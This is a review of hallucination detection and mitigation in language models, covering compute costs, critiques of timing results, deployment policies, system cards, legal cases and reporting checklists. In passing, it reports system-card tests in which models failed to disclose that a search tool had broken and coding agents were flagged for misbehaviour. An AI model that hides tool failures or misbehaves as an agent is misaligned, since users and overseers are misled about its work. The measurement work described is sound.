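Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters has answered a question in 100 tokens. Method A draws ten more answers of the same length from it. Method B has a 70-billion-parameter judge read the question and answer, 200 tokens in all, and write a 10-token verdict. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, which gives:

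| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 1,000 | 10 |
| Operations | 16 trillion | 29 trillion |
| Memory for a second model | None | About 140 GB |

Method A generates 100 times as many tokens, but method B needs nearly twice as many operations and far more memory.

Latency, the time a user waits, also depends on how the operator schedules the work. Method A's ten samples take about as long as one answer if they run in parallel, and ten times as long if they run one after another. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the same hardware still has lower throughput, the number of answers completed per second. Price can rank the methods differently again, because providers of commercial models set separate rates for input and output tokens. A change in those rates can make one method cheaper than another even if the computation stays the same.

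### Sampling every answer or only suspect ones

If generating one answer takes 1 unit of compute, ten extra samples bring the total to 11 before any answers are compared. Comparing the ten samples pairwise takes up to 45 comparisons (10 × 9 / 2). Some methods need fewer, such as SelfCheckGPT, which makes ten because it compares each sample only with the original answer. If a small entailment model uses 0.01 units per comparison, 45 comparisons add 0.45 units. If an LLM judge uses 0.2 units per comparison, they add 9 units and bring the total to 20.

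A two-stage system saves money by running a cheap probe on every answer and the sampler only on those the probe flags. Ignoring comparisons, the average cost is

average cost = 1 + cost of probe + share flagged × cost of extra samples

If the probe uses almost no compute and flags 20% of answers, the average compute per answer is 1 + 0.2 × 10, or about 3 units instead of 11.

The share of answers flagged rises with the hallucination rate. The detector described earlier, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, would flag 23% of answers at a hallucination rate of 5%, 32% at 20% and 50% at 50%. The average compute would be 3.3, 4.2 and 6 units, respectively. Developers who measure compute overhead on easy questions will therefore underestimate it for a service whose users ask hard ones.

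The sampler also can't find hallucinations that the probe missed. If both stages have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and their mistakes are independent, the combined system catches 64% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 4% of correct answers. At a base rate of 5%, precision rises from 17% for the probe alone to 46%. The combined system therefore saves compute and raises fewer false alarms, but it misses more hallucinations. In practice, both stages will probably miss some of the same errors, such as those the model makes confidently, so the real figures will differ.

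Average latency can understate the delay for flagged answers. If an answer takes 2 seconds and sampling adds 3 seconds for the 20% of answers that are flagged, the mean rises to 2.6 seconds and the median stays at 2. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of answers arrive, is 5 seconds.

*HalluScan* includes a more flexible version of this idea, which chooses a detector for each question based on the input's characteristics. Cherif reports that it reduces cost about 1.7-fold, or roughly 41%. The abstract describes the loss of quality only as "minimal". Papers that make such a claim should also report accuracy before and after routing, since always choosing the cheapest detector would save money too.

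### What the PARALLAX timings leave out

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed detectors on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B. The table includes two variants of their own probe, DRIFT. DRIFT-logp uses statistics of the token probabilities instead of activations, and DRIFT-concat omits layer differences.

| Method | Time per prompt | Memory | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT-logp | 2.1 ms | 11 MB | 0.615 |
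| SAPLMA | 111 ms | 635 MB | 0.751 |
| DRIFT-concat | 541 ms | 2,539 MB | 0.737 |
| DRIFT | 1,191 ms | 4,243 MB | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Ten extra model passes, no time given | Not given | 0.558 |

The timer starts once the activations are already in memory. The researchers say that extracting them takes another 9.6 ms per prompt, after 15.6 seconds to load the model. But the caption of their overhead table describes both numbers as disk-load times, and 15.6 seconds divided by 1,634 prompts is about 9.5 ms. The 9.6 ms is therefore probably the time to read stored activations, in which case the reported times exclude running a 70-billion-parameter model to produce them.

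Leaving out the compute used to run the model is reasonable if the probe reads the activations while the model writes its answer, because the model has to run anyway. It isn't reasonable if the operator's software can't save activations during generation and has to put the finished text through the model again, or if the probe checks text from a different model.

The researchers also treat similar methods differently. They list a baseline that averages token probabilities among the methods that need full model inference and give no time for it, but they report a time of 2.1 ms for DRIFT-logp, which uses the same probabilities. They also list DRIFT-logp as needing no labels, although they describe it as a trained classifier.

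The 111 ms for SAPLMA looks too long for scoring one answer. In this study, SAPLMA is a logistic regression on a single layer, so a score takes 8,192 multiplications and a sum, which should take far less than a millisecond. Li and colleagues measured 0.76 ms for their version on a smaller model. The 111 ms may include the time to fit the probe, which an operator does only once.

For SelfCheckGPT, the researchers estimate about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt. At that rate, the 1,634 TruthfulQA prompts would take 272 GPU-hours, or 34 hours on their eight-GPU server. Yet they say their slowest baseline was a different method, which took about six hours per dataset. Either the ten-minute estimate is too high or they ran SelfCheckGPT on only some of the prompts. Ten extra passes certainly take much more compute than a probe, but readers can't tell from the table how much more.

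They also plot accuracy against time and place DRIFT-logp, SAPLMA and DRIFT-concat on the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. By their own figures, DRIFT-concat doesn't belong there, because SAPLMA is faster, uses less memory and has a higher AUROC. But DRIFT-concat did slightly better than SAPLMA on average across all 12 models (0.718 versus 0.706), so it might be on the frontier if the researchers timed every model.

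### Cost@N in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues propose a measure called Cost@N, the time it takes to apply a detector to N examples on fixed hardware. They divide it into preparing the evidence (such as extra samples or activations), training the detector and scoring the answers. In an appendix to *OpenHalDet*, they report Cost@100 for Llama-3.2-3B on one Nvidia H800 GPU, averaged over four datasets. These are some of the results:

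| Detector | Extra calls per example | Extra tokens per example | Cost@100 | Final scoring per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 s | 0.06 ms |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 0 | 4.6 s | 0.76 ms |
| SAR | 5 | 224.3 | 5.1 s | 55.89 ms |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3.2 | 10.9 s | 0.05 ms |
| MIND | 0 | 0 | 84.3 s | 4.38 ms |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68.3 | 173.9 s | 0.20 ms |
| LN-Entropy | 5 | 224.3 | 435.3 s | 0.03 ms |
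| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224.3 | 443.8 s | 74.02 ms |
| SEP | 5 | 224.3 | 452.9 s | 0.87 ms |

LN-Entropy, which measures uncertainty from the likelihoods of sampled answers, has the fastest final scoring step, so a paper that timed only that step would rank it first. But its total compute overhead is 97 times that of perplexity. Call counts can also mislead, because stated confidence and self-evaluation each need one extra call, but self-evaluation generates about 21 times as many tokens and takes 16 times as long.

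For semantic entropy, sampling takes over four seconds per example and comparing the samples takes only 74 milliseconds, although the comparisons would take longer with an LLM judge. LN-Entropy's total time is about 19 milliseconds per extra token. Generating the five samples in parallel could take much less time with the same number of tokens.

SAR also uses the likelihoods of five sampled answers, so its time of 5.1 seconds almost certainly leaves out the sampling. Including it would bring the total to about 440 seconds and move SAR from among the fastest detectors to among the slowest.

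SEP has the opposite problem. Its Cost@100 is the highest in the table, but its running time after training should be close to SAPLMA's. SEP is a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so it needs samples for its training examples but not for the answers it checks later. The table would have shown this if it had listed preparation, training and scoring times separately. It does have a column for time on the detector's side alone, which equals Cost@100 for 16 of the 17 detectors. The two figures differ only for MIND, at 0.5 and 84.3 seconds.

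The AUROC column in the same table is a poor basis for a plot of accuracy against compute overhead. Each timing run used at most 100 examples per dataset, which leaves about 60 for training and 20 for testing. MIND scores 0.629 there but averages 0.755 on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues used accuracy from the full evaluation for their own plot. On question answering, perplexity averaged 0.712 and LN-Entropy 0.697, so LN-Entropy's five extra samples brought no benefit. They may have helped on code, where perplexity averaged 0.544 and LN-Entropy 0.679, though the code test sets are small.

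### Comparing methods at the same budget

A method that uses 11 units of computation should beat the best alternative use of 11 units, not just an ordinary answer that uses 1. The operator could use the other 10 units for retrieval, for extra samples with a vote for the most common answer, or for a larger model.

An 8-billion-parameter model that draws ten extra samples uses about as many operations as one answer from an 88-billion-parameter model, so a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model would take less compute. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, the small model with sampling gives 550 right answers and 150 wrong ones and withholds the rest, while the 70-billion-parameter model with a simple confidence threshold gives 620 right and 150 wrong. The sampling method then isn't worth the extra compute, even if it greatly improves the small model. The conclusion could change for an operator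 whose hardware can't hold the larger model, so authors should say which resource they kept equal.

The comparison should also include simpler methods that use the same samples. For example, Janiak and colleagues' baseline, which uses only the average length of the answers, did almost as well as semantic entropy on Mistral without comparing their meanings.

### Does more reasoning reduce hallucination?

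Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort the model puts into it. More reasoning is therefore another way to use extra compute. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated environments where software has access to the true state of the world and can label answers automatically. One environment consists of small grid-based worlds with objects, doors, fire and floods. Another uses long records of an AI agent's work at a computer's command line. The table shows the percentage of answers that were hallucinated at each effort level.

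| Effort | GPT-5.5, grids | Claude Sonnet 4.6, grids | GPT-5.5, command line | Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 7.2 | 13.6 | 20.8 |
| Low | 5.0 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 5.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 17.8 |
| High | 4.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Highest | Not tested | 8.1 | 4.7 | 13.8 |

The effect of extra reasoning varied by task. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% and Sonnet near 8% as the budget rose. On questions about cause and effect, Sonnet's rate rose from 19.7% with no reasoning to 27.1% at the highest setting. On the command-line questions, extra reasoning cut Sonnet's rate by a third and GPT-5.5's by more than half. The effect was larger in chess, the benchmark's third setting, where GPT-5.5 fell from 48.3% without reasoning to 0.3% at medium effort. A developer who saw only the grid-world and cause-and-effect results might conclude that extra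 reasoning is a waste of money.

Part of the difference probably arises because *HalluWorld* counts any answer that contradicts the true state of the simulated world as a hallucination, including a miscalculation about a chess position several moves ahead. Step-by-step reasoning should help prevent such miscalculations, but it may help much less when a model fails to recall a fact about a real person.

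The gains may also hide worse abstention. On command-line questions where the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 19.2% without reasoning to 23.1% at medium effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention. But those rates correspond to about 20 and 24 errors on 104 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

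An effort setting such as "medium" may mean different numbers of tokens for the two models, and for one model on easy and hard questions, so the table can't show how much hallucination fell per thousand tokens or per dollar. Comparisons between reasoning models and standard ones are even harder to interpret. In the command-line tests, reasoning models could use up to 16,384 output tokens and standard models only 256, and Liu and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison.

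### What to report about overhead

Papers need to describe the conditions behind every timing:

- the hardware, the numerical precision of the model and the software that ran it
- the batch size, and whether extra samples ran in parallel
- the lengths of prompts, answers and any reasoning, as averages and high percentiles
- whether the timer included loading the model, extracting activations and retrieving documents

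Authors should report one-off and per-answer overhead separately, along with the number of labels and how long people took to produce those labels. If a method reuses stored samples or activations, the paper should report its overhead both with and without the work of producing them. Counts of calls, input tokens and output tokens are useful alongside timings because they don't depend on the speed of the hardware. If authors give a price, they should include its date and the rates used to calculate it.

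For latency, a paper should give the median and the 95th or 99th percentile at a stated level of traffic. For a two-stage system, it should also give the share of answers that reach the second stage and the base rate of hallucinations in the test. For the hypothetical system above, the paper could say: "At a base rate of 5%, the probe sent 23% of answers to the sampler. Average compute rose from 1 unit to 3.3, median latency stayed at 2 seconds, and the 95th percentile rose from 2 to 5 seconds. The system caught 64% of hallucinations, compared with 80% when we sampled every answer."

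Authors should plot accuracy against compute for every method, including the baselines that use the least compute. A sampling method should appear as a curve from one extra sample to the largest number tested, because two samples may give most of the benefit of ten. For a detector, the vertical axis could show recall at a fixed rate of false alarms. For a mitigation, it could show the number of right answers at a fixed number of wrong ones. The points need confidence intervals, since a small accuracy advantage may disappear on new data while the extra compute is still required.

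## What shows that a mitigation works in deployment?

A hospital that buys a hallucination filter will run it on its own staff's questions, with whatever model its supplier currently offers, and someone will have to deal with the answers it flags. Benchmark studies usually don't test these conditions. A filter that performed well on 1,000 test questions can still be useless if the supplier doesn't expose the model activations the filter needs, or if doctors ignore its warnings.

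### Conditions for deployment

Access to the model determines which methods can run, and a buyer of a closed model usually can't run a probe. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) propose a framework for banks and similar firms and regard internal monitoring as a tool for in-house teams. For a closed model, they suggest passing its answer through a separate open-weight model and measuring that model's uncertainty. They acknowledge that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, not the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

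Some measures also need the right answer, which a live system doesn't have. Pesaranghader and Li recommend expected calibration error for catching confident mistakes, but it is an average over answers that someone has already labelled. An operator can use it to tell whether a model is overconfident in general, but not to flag a new answer.

The test questions should be a random sample of what users ask, because a detector's precision depends on the base rate of hallucinations. Real users also leave out context, ask follow-up questions and sometimes ask things that have no answer. The delay they will accept depends on the task. A lawyer preparing a brief might wait a minute for a checked answer, but a caller talking to a voice assistant won't.

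Models also change after the test. A probe reads the activations of one version, so an update can make it useless even if the new model is better. A detector that uses only text will still run, but it may flag far more or fewer answers at the same threshold. One model name can also cover several versions. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, the comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

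The remaining conditions are a rule for what happens to flagged answers and evidence of how users respond to it.

### Four policies for a flagged answer

If 5% of answers are hallucinated, the detector described earlier (80% sensitivity and 80% specificity) flags 40 hallucinated answers and 190 correct ones in every 1,000 answers, and misses 10 hallucinated ones. An operator could block the flagged answers, show them with a warning, retrieve documents and try again, or send them to a human reviewer. The table uses invented assumptions about users, retrieval and reviewers to show what might happen under each policy.

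| Policy | Assumption | Errors left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | None | 10 | 190 correct answers withheld |
| Hedge | Users check 30% of flagged answers and spot every error | 38 | 57 correct answers checked |
| Retrieve and retry | 20 errors corrected, 10 correct answers spoiled | 40 | 230 extra retrievals |
| Send to a person | Reviewers correct 32 of the 40 errors | 18 | 230 reviews |

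Every row uses the same detector, so the operator can't use its AUROC to choose a policy. Different assumptions could also reverse the order of the last three policies.

Blocking leaves the fewest errors here, but a user whose answer is withheld may guess, give up or ask another chatbot that has no filter. A study of blocking should therefore measure how many users complete their task correctly, including those who go elsewhere. Counting only delivered answers would miss errors that users pick up from other sources.

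For hedging, the outcome to measure is how many false statements users accept, both with and without a warning. About 83% of the warnings in the example are on correct answers, so users may learn to ignore them. They may also trust an answer more because it has no warning. Suppose that before the operator added warnings, users checked 10% of all answers and caught 5 of the 50 errors. If they now check only flagged answers, and only 10% of those, they will catch 4. Users would then catch slightly fewer errors with the warnings than without them, even though the detector worked as its benchmark results predicted. A randomised trial could detect this by running the detector for everyone but showing its warnings to only half the users.

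Reports on retrying should count both the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it spoils. In the example, the retry corrects half of the flagged errors, but it would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than 20 of the 190 correct answers. The result also depends on the retrieved documents. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the latest retrieved figure is 5.00%. If the retrieved document were out of date, the same check could replace a correct rate with an old one.

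Studies should also test what happens when retrieval fails. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Astra card, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work. The score is the share of cases in which the final message doesn't disclose that the search failed. At maximum reasoning effort, the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times Astra's. The text of the card gives only that ratio, which would be the same for a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

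Pesaranghader and Li suggest human review when a model's repeated readings of a field in a financial document disagree. At three minutes per reviewed answer, the reviewers in the example would spend 11.5 hours for every 1,000 answers, or about 22 minutes for each error they correct. Researchers should measure reviewers' accuracy at their normal workload, since people who mostly see correct answers may start approving everything. They should also report how long users wait and how often reviewers change a correct answer to a wrong one.

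### Field evidence

Few published studies test hallucination mitigations on real users, and randomised trials are especially rare. Most of the evidence described so far comes from benchmarks, where no one acts on the answers.

The closest large field study concerns a different use of warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) evaluated a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built with an OpenAI model. The tool reviewed clinicians' decisions during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Physicians reviewed a sample of records from the study's 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The outcomes that patients reported did not differ significantly between the two groups.

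The tool checked for clinicians' mistakes, not a model's hallucinations, so these figures don't measure how well a hallucination filter would work. But the study measured decisions and patient outcomes as well as the quality of the tool's output. Clinicians also resolved more of the red warnings after Penda added coaching and feedback, so a trial of hallucination warnings could produce different results in two hospitals that use the same software but roll it out differently.

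### System cards

Developers of the leading models publish their own hallucination results in system cards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra's hallucination test |
|---|---|
| Source of queries | Anonymised conversations that users flagged |
| Tool access | Not stated |
| Grader | Not stated |
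| Denominator | Responses, but the number is not stated |
| Abstentions | Not stated |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | No, because the conversations are private |

OpenAI says Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the error the user flagged. It charts the results but doesn't give the rates in the text. It also warns that the test conversations are unusually error-prone and that the rates should not be read as rates in normal use.

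OpenAI's choice of conversations could favour the new model even when it is compared with an older one. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, and half of each model's errors are in conversations that the other handles correctly. On a test made only of conversations where the older model made errors, the older model is wrong 100% of the time and the newer one 50%, although neither is better overall. A test made from the newer model's errors would give the opposite result. How much this affects the comparison for Astra depends on which models produced the flagged errors, which the card identifies only as "prior models". OpenAI's second measure is more prone to this problem, because a new model can avoid the flagged error by making a different one.

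Users also flag only the mistakes they notice. A convincing false statement about an obscure drug might never enter the test, though it could do more harm than an obvious mistake.

In an update to the card, OpenAI says that two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also make substantially fewer factual errors than their predecessors, but shorter answers may explain part of the improvement. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, their answers were about 45% and 35% shorter. If the risk of an error is the same for every character, cutting 45% of the text would by itself lower the share of responses with an error from 10% to 5.6%. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length but doesn't mention doing so for its hallucination results. Astra's HealthBench answers were almost as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so there is less reason to suspect the same effect in Astra.

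OpenAI reports another kind of failure much more fully in the same card. It reran 50,319 tasks from its employees' real use to estimate how often GPT-6 Sol would misbehave as a coding agent. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for more serious misbehaviour (0.083% of tasks), compared with 66 (0.131%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that these results come from staff rather than customers, but it reports the source, the counts and the denominator. A similar rerun of randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations, with checked labels, would be better evidence about hallucination than a set of flagged failures.

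AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that OpenAI measured the hallucination rates in its GPT-5.2 card on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and used an AI grader with web access to check the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

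The article describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40 percent. Compared with GPT-5.1, errors fell by 47% per claim and 34% per response. Compared with GPT-5, which did better than GPT-5.1, they fell by 27% and 21%. The reported improvement could therefore range from 21% to 47%, depending on which older model is used for comparison and whether errors are measured per claim or per response.

Anthropic's reporting varies between documents. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 begins with results on weapons risks, hacking, harmful requests and safety as an agent, which don't show how often the model states falsehoods. In the summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls hallucination "markedly improved" without giving a figure beside the claim, so readers who stop there can't tell whether the model answers more questions correctly or declines to answer more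 often.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports Claude Mythos Preview's results on a test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that originally existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, it was right on 32.7%, and about 27% of its definite answers were wrong. Readers can calculate this error rate only because Anthropic's card counts "unsure" answers separately from wrong ones.

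Outside tests can reveal changes that a single score hides. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on it than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half its answers were wrong. If a model got 60% of questions right and had a rate of 50%, it would be wrong on 20% of all questions and on 25% of those it attempted.

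### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucination

Independent tests are most useful when a product claim is absolute. LexisNexis advertised its legal research assistant, Lexis+ AI, as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested it in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), along with two tools from Thomson Reuters and the general-purpose model GPT-4. They wrote down their plan beforehand, put 202 legal questions to the tools in 2024 and assessed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

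Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. None of the three was close to free of hallucination, but both commercial tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which is some evidence that searching legal documents helps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the tools differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

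Abstention affects this comparison too. Ask Practical Law AI, the other Thomson Reuters tool, also hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, a category that includes refusals. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

The advertisement could be true in the narrow sense that every "linked citation" leads to a real case, even if the case doesn't support the sentence beside it. A lawyer would probably expect the case to support the sentence too, so the seller needs to say which meaning it tested.

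The study doesn't estimate how often lawyers receive hallucinated answers, because the researchers included questions with false premises and others chosen to be difficult. The products have also changed since 2024. Thomson Reuters at first declined to let the researchers use the Westlaw tool, and they could test it only after releasing an early version of the study. Buyers should be able to check a seller's claims without needing the seller's permission.

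### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts clinical summaries from patients' records. At least four hospitals in Texas used it. The company advertised error rates below 1 in 100,000 for both "critical" and "severe" hallucinations. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement over these claims. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have misled hospitals.

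Both rates need a stated denominator. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At one error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 summaries would contain a severe hallucination. If the rate were per statement and each summary contained 20 statements, there would be about 1,080 severe hallucinations. The definition of "severe" matters as much, because a narrow one can make almost any rate look small.

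Such a low rate is also hard to prove. Reviewers who found no severe hallucinations in 300,000 randomly chosen summaries could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At two minutes per summary, the review would take 10,000 hours, and they would need to check more summaries if they sometimes missed errors. An automatic judge wouldn't solve the problem, because even a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real error.

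The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company makes promises without admitting wrongdoing. If Pieces advertises such a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated or, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains, have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the data or models used in training, the intended use, and known limitations and misuses that could harm people. It must give customers what they need to monitor the output for patterns of inaccuracy.

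Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces said its settlement was not financial. The company denied any wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate, Healthcare Dive reported. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the Attorney General can end it after one. No court decided whether the advertised rate was right, so the case doesn't prove that it was false. The case does show that a regulator may treat an unexplained hallucination rate as a deceptive claim.

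Later enforcement actions over hallucination rates are hard to find. The nearest case is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 settlement with Workado, which advertised a tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the tool's model had been trained for academic writing and was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. This alleged fault resembles the poor transfer between datasets described earlier. Workado agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

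### What to report about deployment

Anyone who claims a mitigation is ready for use should name the intended users, the task, the model version and the access the method requires. They should also list the conditions they did not test, such as other languages, longer documents or users with less training. A hospital, for example, can then see whether its use falls outside the evidence.

The report should explain how the system handles flagged answers and what happens when part of the system fails. If the retrieval service stops working or no reviewer is available, the system might refuse to answer, or it might deliver unchecked answers without alerting anyone. The results should include an outcome that suits the way flagged answers are handled, such as how many tasks are completed if the system blocks them, or how many false statements are accepted if it hedges them.

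Monitoring after release has to include answers that the detector didn't flag. In the earlier example, 10 of the 770 unflagged answers were hallucinated, and an operator who reviewed only flagged answers would miss them. Operators should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hallucination rate from 5% to 7%, they would need about 2,200 labelled answers from before the change and as many from after it.

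Finally, developers should decide in advance which result would make them withdraw the claim. For a hospital pharmacy, a complete statement could read: "We tested the filter on 2,200 randomly chosen questions from our pharmacists, using the March version of the model. We did not test questions from nurses or patients. Flagged answers go to a duty pharmacist, and the system declines to answer if one is not available. After every update, we label another 2,200 delivered answers, including unflagged ones, and will withdraw the claim if more than 3% are hallucinated."

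## Which reporting standards exist, and what should a full report contain?

No organisation appears to have issued a reporting standard specifically for hallucination results, although the large catalogues of technical bodies such as ISO, IEEE and ITU may contain one. Authors can borrow from medical checklists, conference rules and official guidance on testing language models. A few of these are binding and carry penalties. Others are checklists that experts agreed on through a formal process, but they bind authors only if a journal adopts them. Guidance from public bodies is mostly voluntary, and researchers' own recommendations have no authority beyond the evidence behind them.

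### Binding rules

The most specific legal duty to explain a hallucination rate applies to one company, Pieces Technologies, under its settlement with Texas. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), the duty covers any "metric, benchmark, or similar measurement". Pieces therefore can't avoid it by advertising an accuracy score instead of a hallucination rate. Other companies must obey general laws against deceptive advertising, which don't specify what a claim about hallucination must include.

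Some research conferences require authors to complete a reporting checklist. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist, which covers topics including limitations, error bars and computing resources. The checklist for Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences also covers computing budgets, as well as the instructions and pay that annotators received. Authors must answer the questions, but they may answer "no" and give a reason, so a paper without error bars can still comply.

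### Consensus checklists

TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in healthcare. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) adapted it from a checklist for medical prediction models and published it in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. They drew up 64 candidate items and put them to experts in a shortened Delphi process, a survey method for reaching agreement. The final version has 19 items with 50 subitems, of which 32 apply to every study.

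Several of these items suit hallucination research. Authors report how they chose any classification threshold, who labelled the outputs, what instructions the labellers had and how often the labellers agreed. If a model did the labelling, authors describe that too. They also report computing resources, except in studies of a model in a clinical workflow, where extra delay might matter most. The glossary defines hallucination as text "unrelated or loosely related to the input data". Read literally, this definition might exclude a false answer that stays on the subject, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, so authors still need to state their own.

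CHART covers studies that test chatbots' health advice. For *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), the CHART Collaborative reviewed 137 such studies and ran a Delphi survey. A 48-member panel approved each item with at least 80% agreement. The checklist has 12 items with 39 subitems. Authors who follow it define the ground truth, describe the people who judged the answers, say whether those people knew which chatbot they were judging, and provide all the prompts and responses. The checklist has no item on compute.

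CHART also has no item on abstention. In one of its invented examples, researchers count any response without a clinical decision as incorrect, so a refusal would add as much to the error count as dangerous advice. However, authors also have to describe how the incorrect responses differed from the ground truth.

STARD-AI is presented as a minimum set of reporting criteria for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its development included a literature review and a survey of international experts, among other steps. It extends the 2015 STARD checklist, under which authors report the counts of positive and negative test results for people with and without the disease. For a hallucination detector, the equivalent is the counts of flagged and unflagged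 answers with and without hallucinations, from which readers can calculate the base rate, precision and recall. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the main additions include the origin of the data, annotation procedures and evaluation on outside data.

The *GUIDE-LLM checklist* is for projects that use a language model as a research tool. Its 14 core items include the exact prompts and human validation of the model's outputs. In a hallucination study, that validation would include checking an LLM judge. The eight optional items include computing resources and the risk of test data leaking into training. The published summary omits how the developers chose the items, so it is hard to tell how widely experts agree with them.

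*Development, Evaluation, and Assessment of Large Language Models (DEAL) Checklist* (Tripathi, Alkhulaifat and colleagues, 2025) provides two medical checklists. DEAL-A is for studies that substantially develop or fine-tune a model, and DEAL-B is for studies that use an existing model with few changes. A study of a probe fits neither description well, because researchers train a new classifier but leave the language model unchanged.

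### Official guidance and individual advice

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of AI 800-2 for public comment. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary and voluntary. In a separate report on statistical uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST applies a family of statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that the statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

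Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to qualify claims and to consider publishing results for individual test items. But the researchers object that the draft doesn't include measuring a model's confidence in its own answers. They also found that wrong answer keys distort measures of confidence. When they removed known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every AI agent scored better at predicting its own failures. A hallucination study with unchecked labels could likewise underestimate a good detector.

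In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends checking LLM judges against human judgments on a representative sample, keeping the judge's logs and reporting uncertainty. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in particular ways. A hallucination rate reflects both, since it depends on what a model knows and how readily it guesses.

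As a starting point, the Network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of test items and keeping the rest for the final evaluation. If a study had 500 answers and 20% were hallucinated, the final set would contain only 20 to 30 hallucinations. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that the number of items usually matters more than the percentage.

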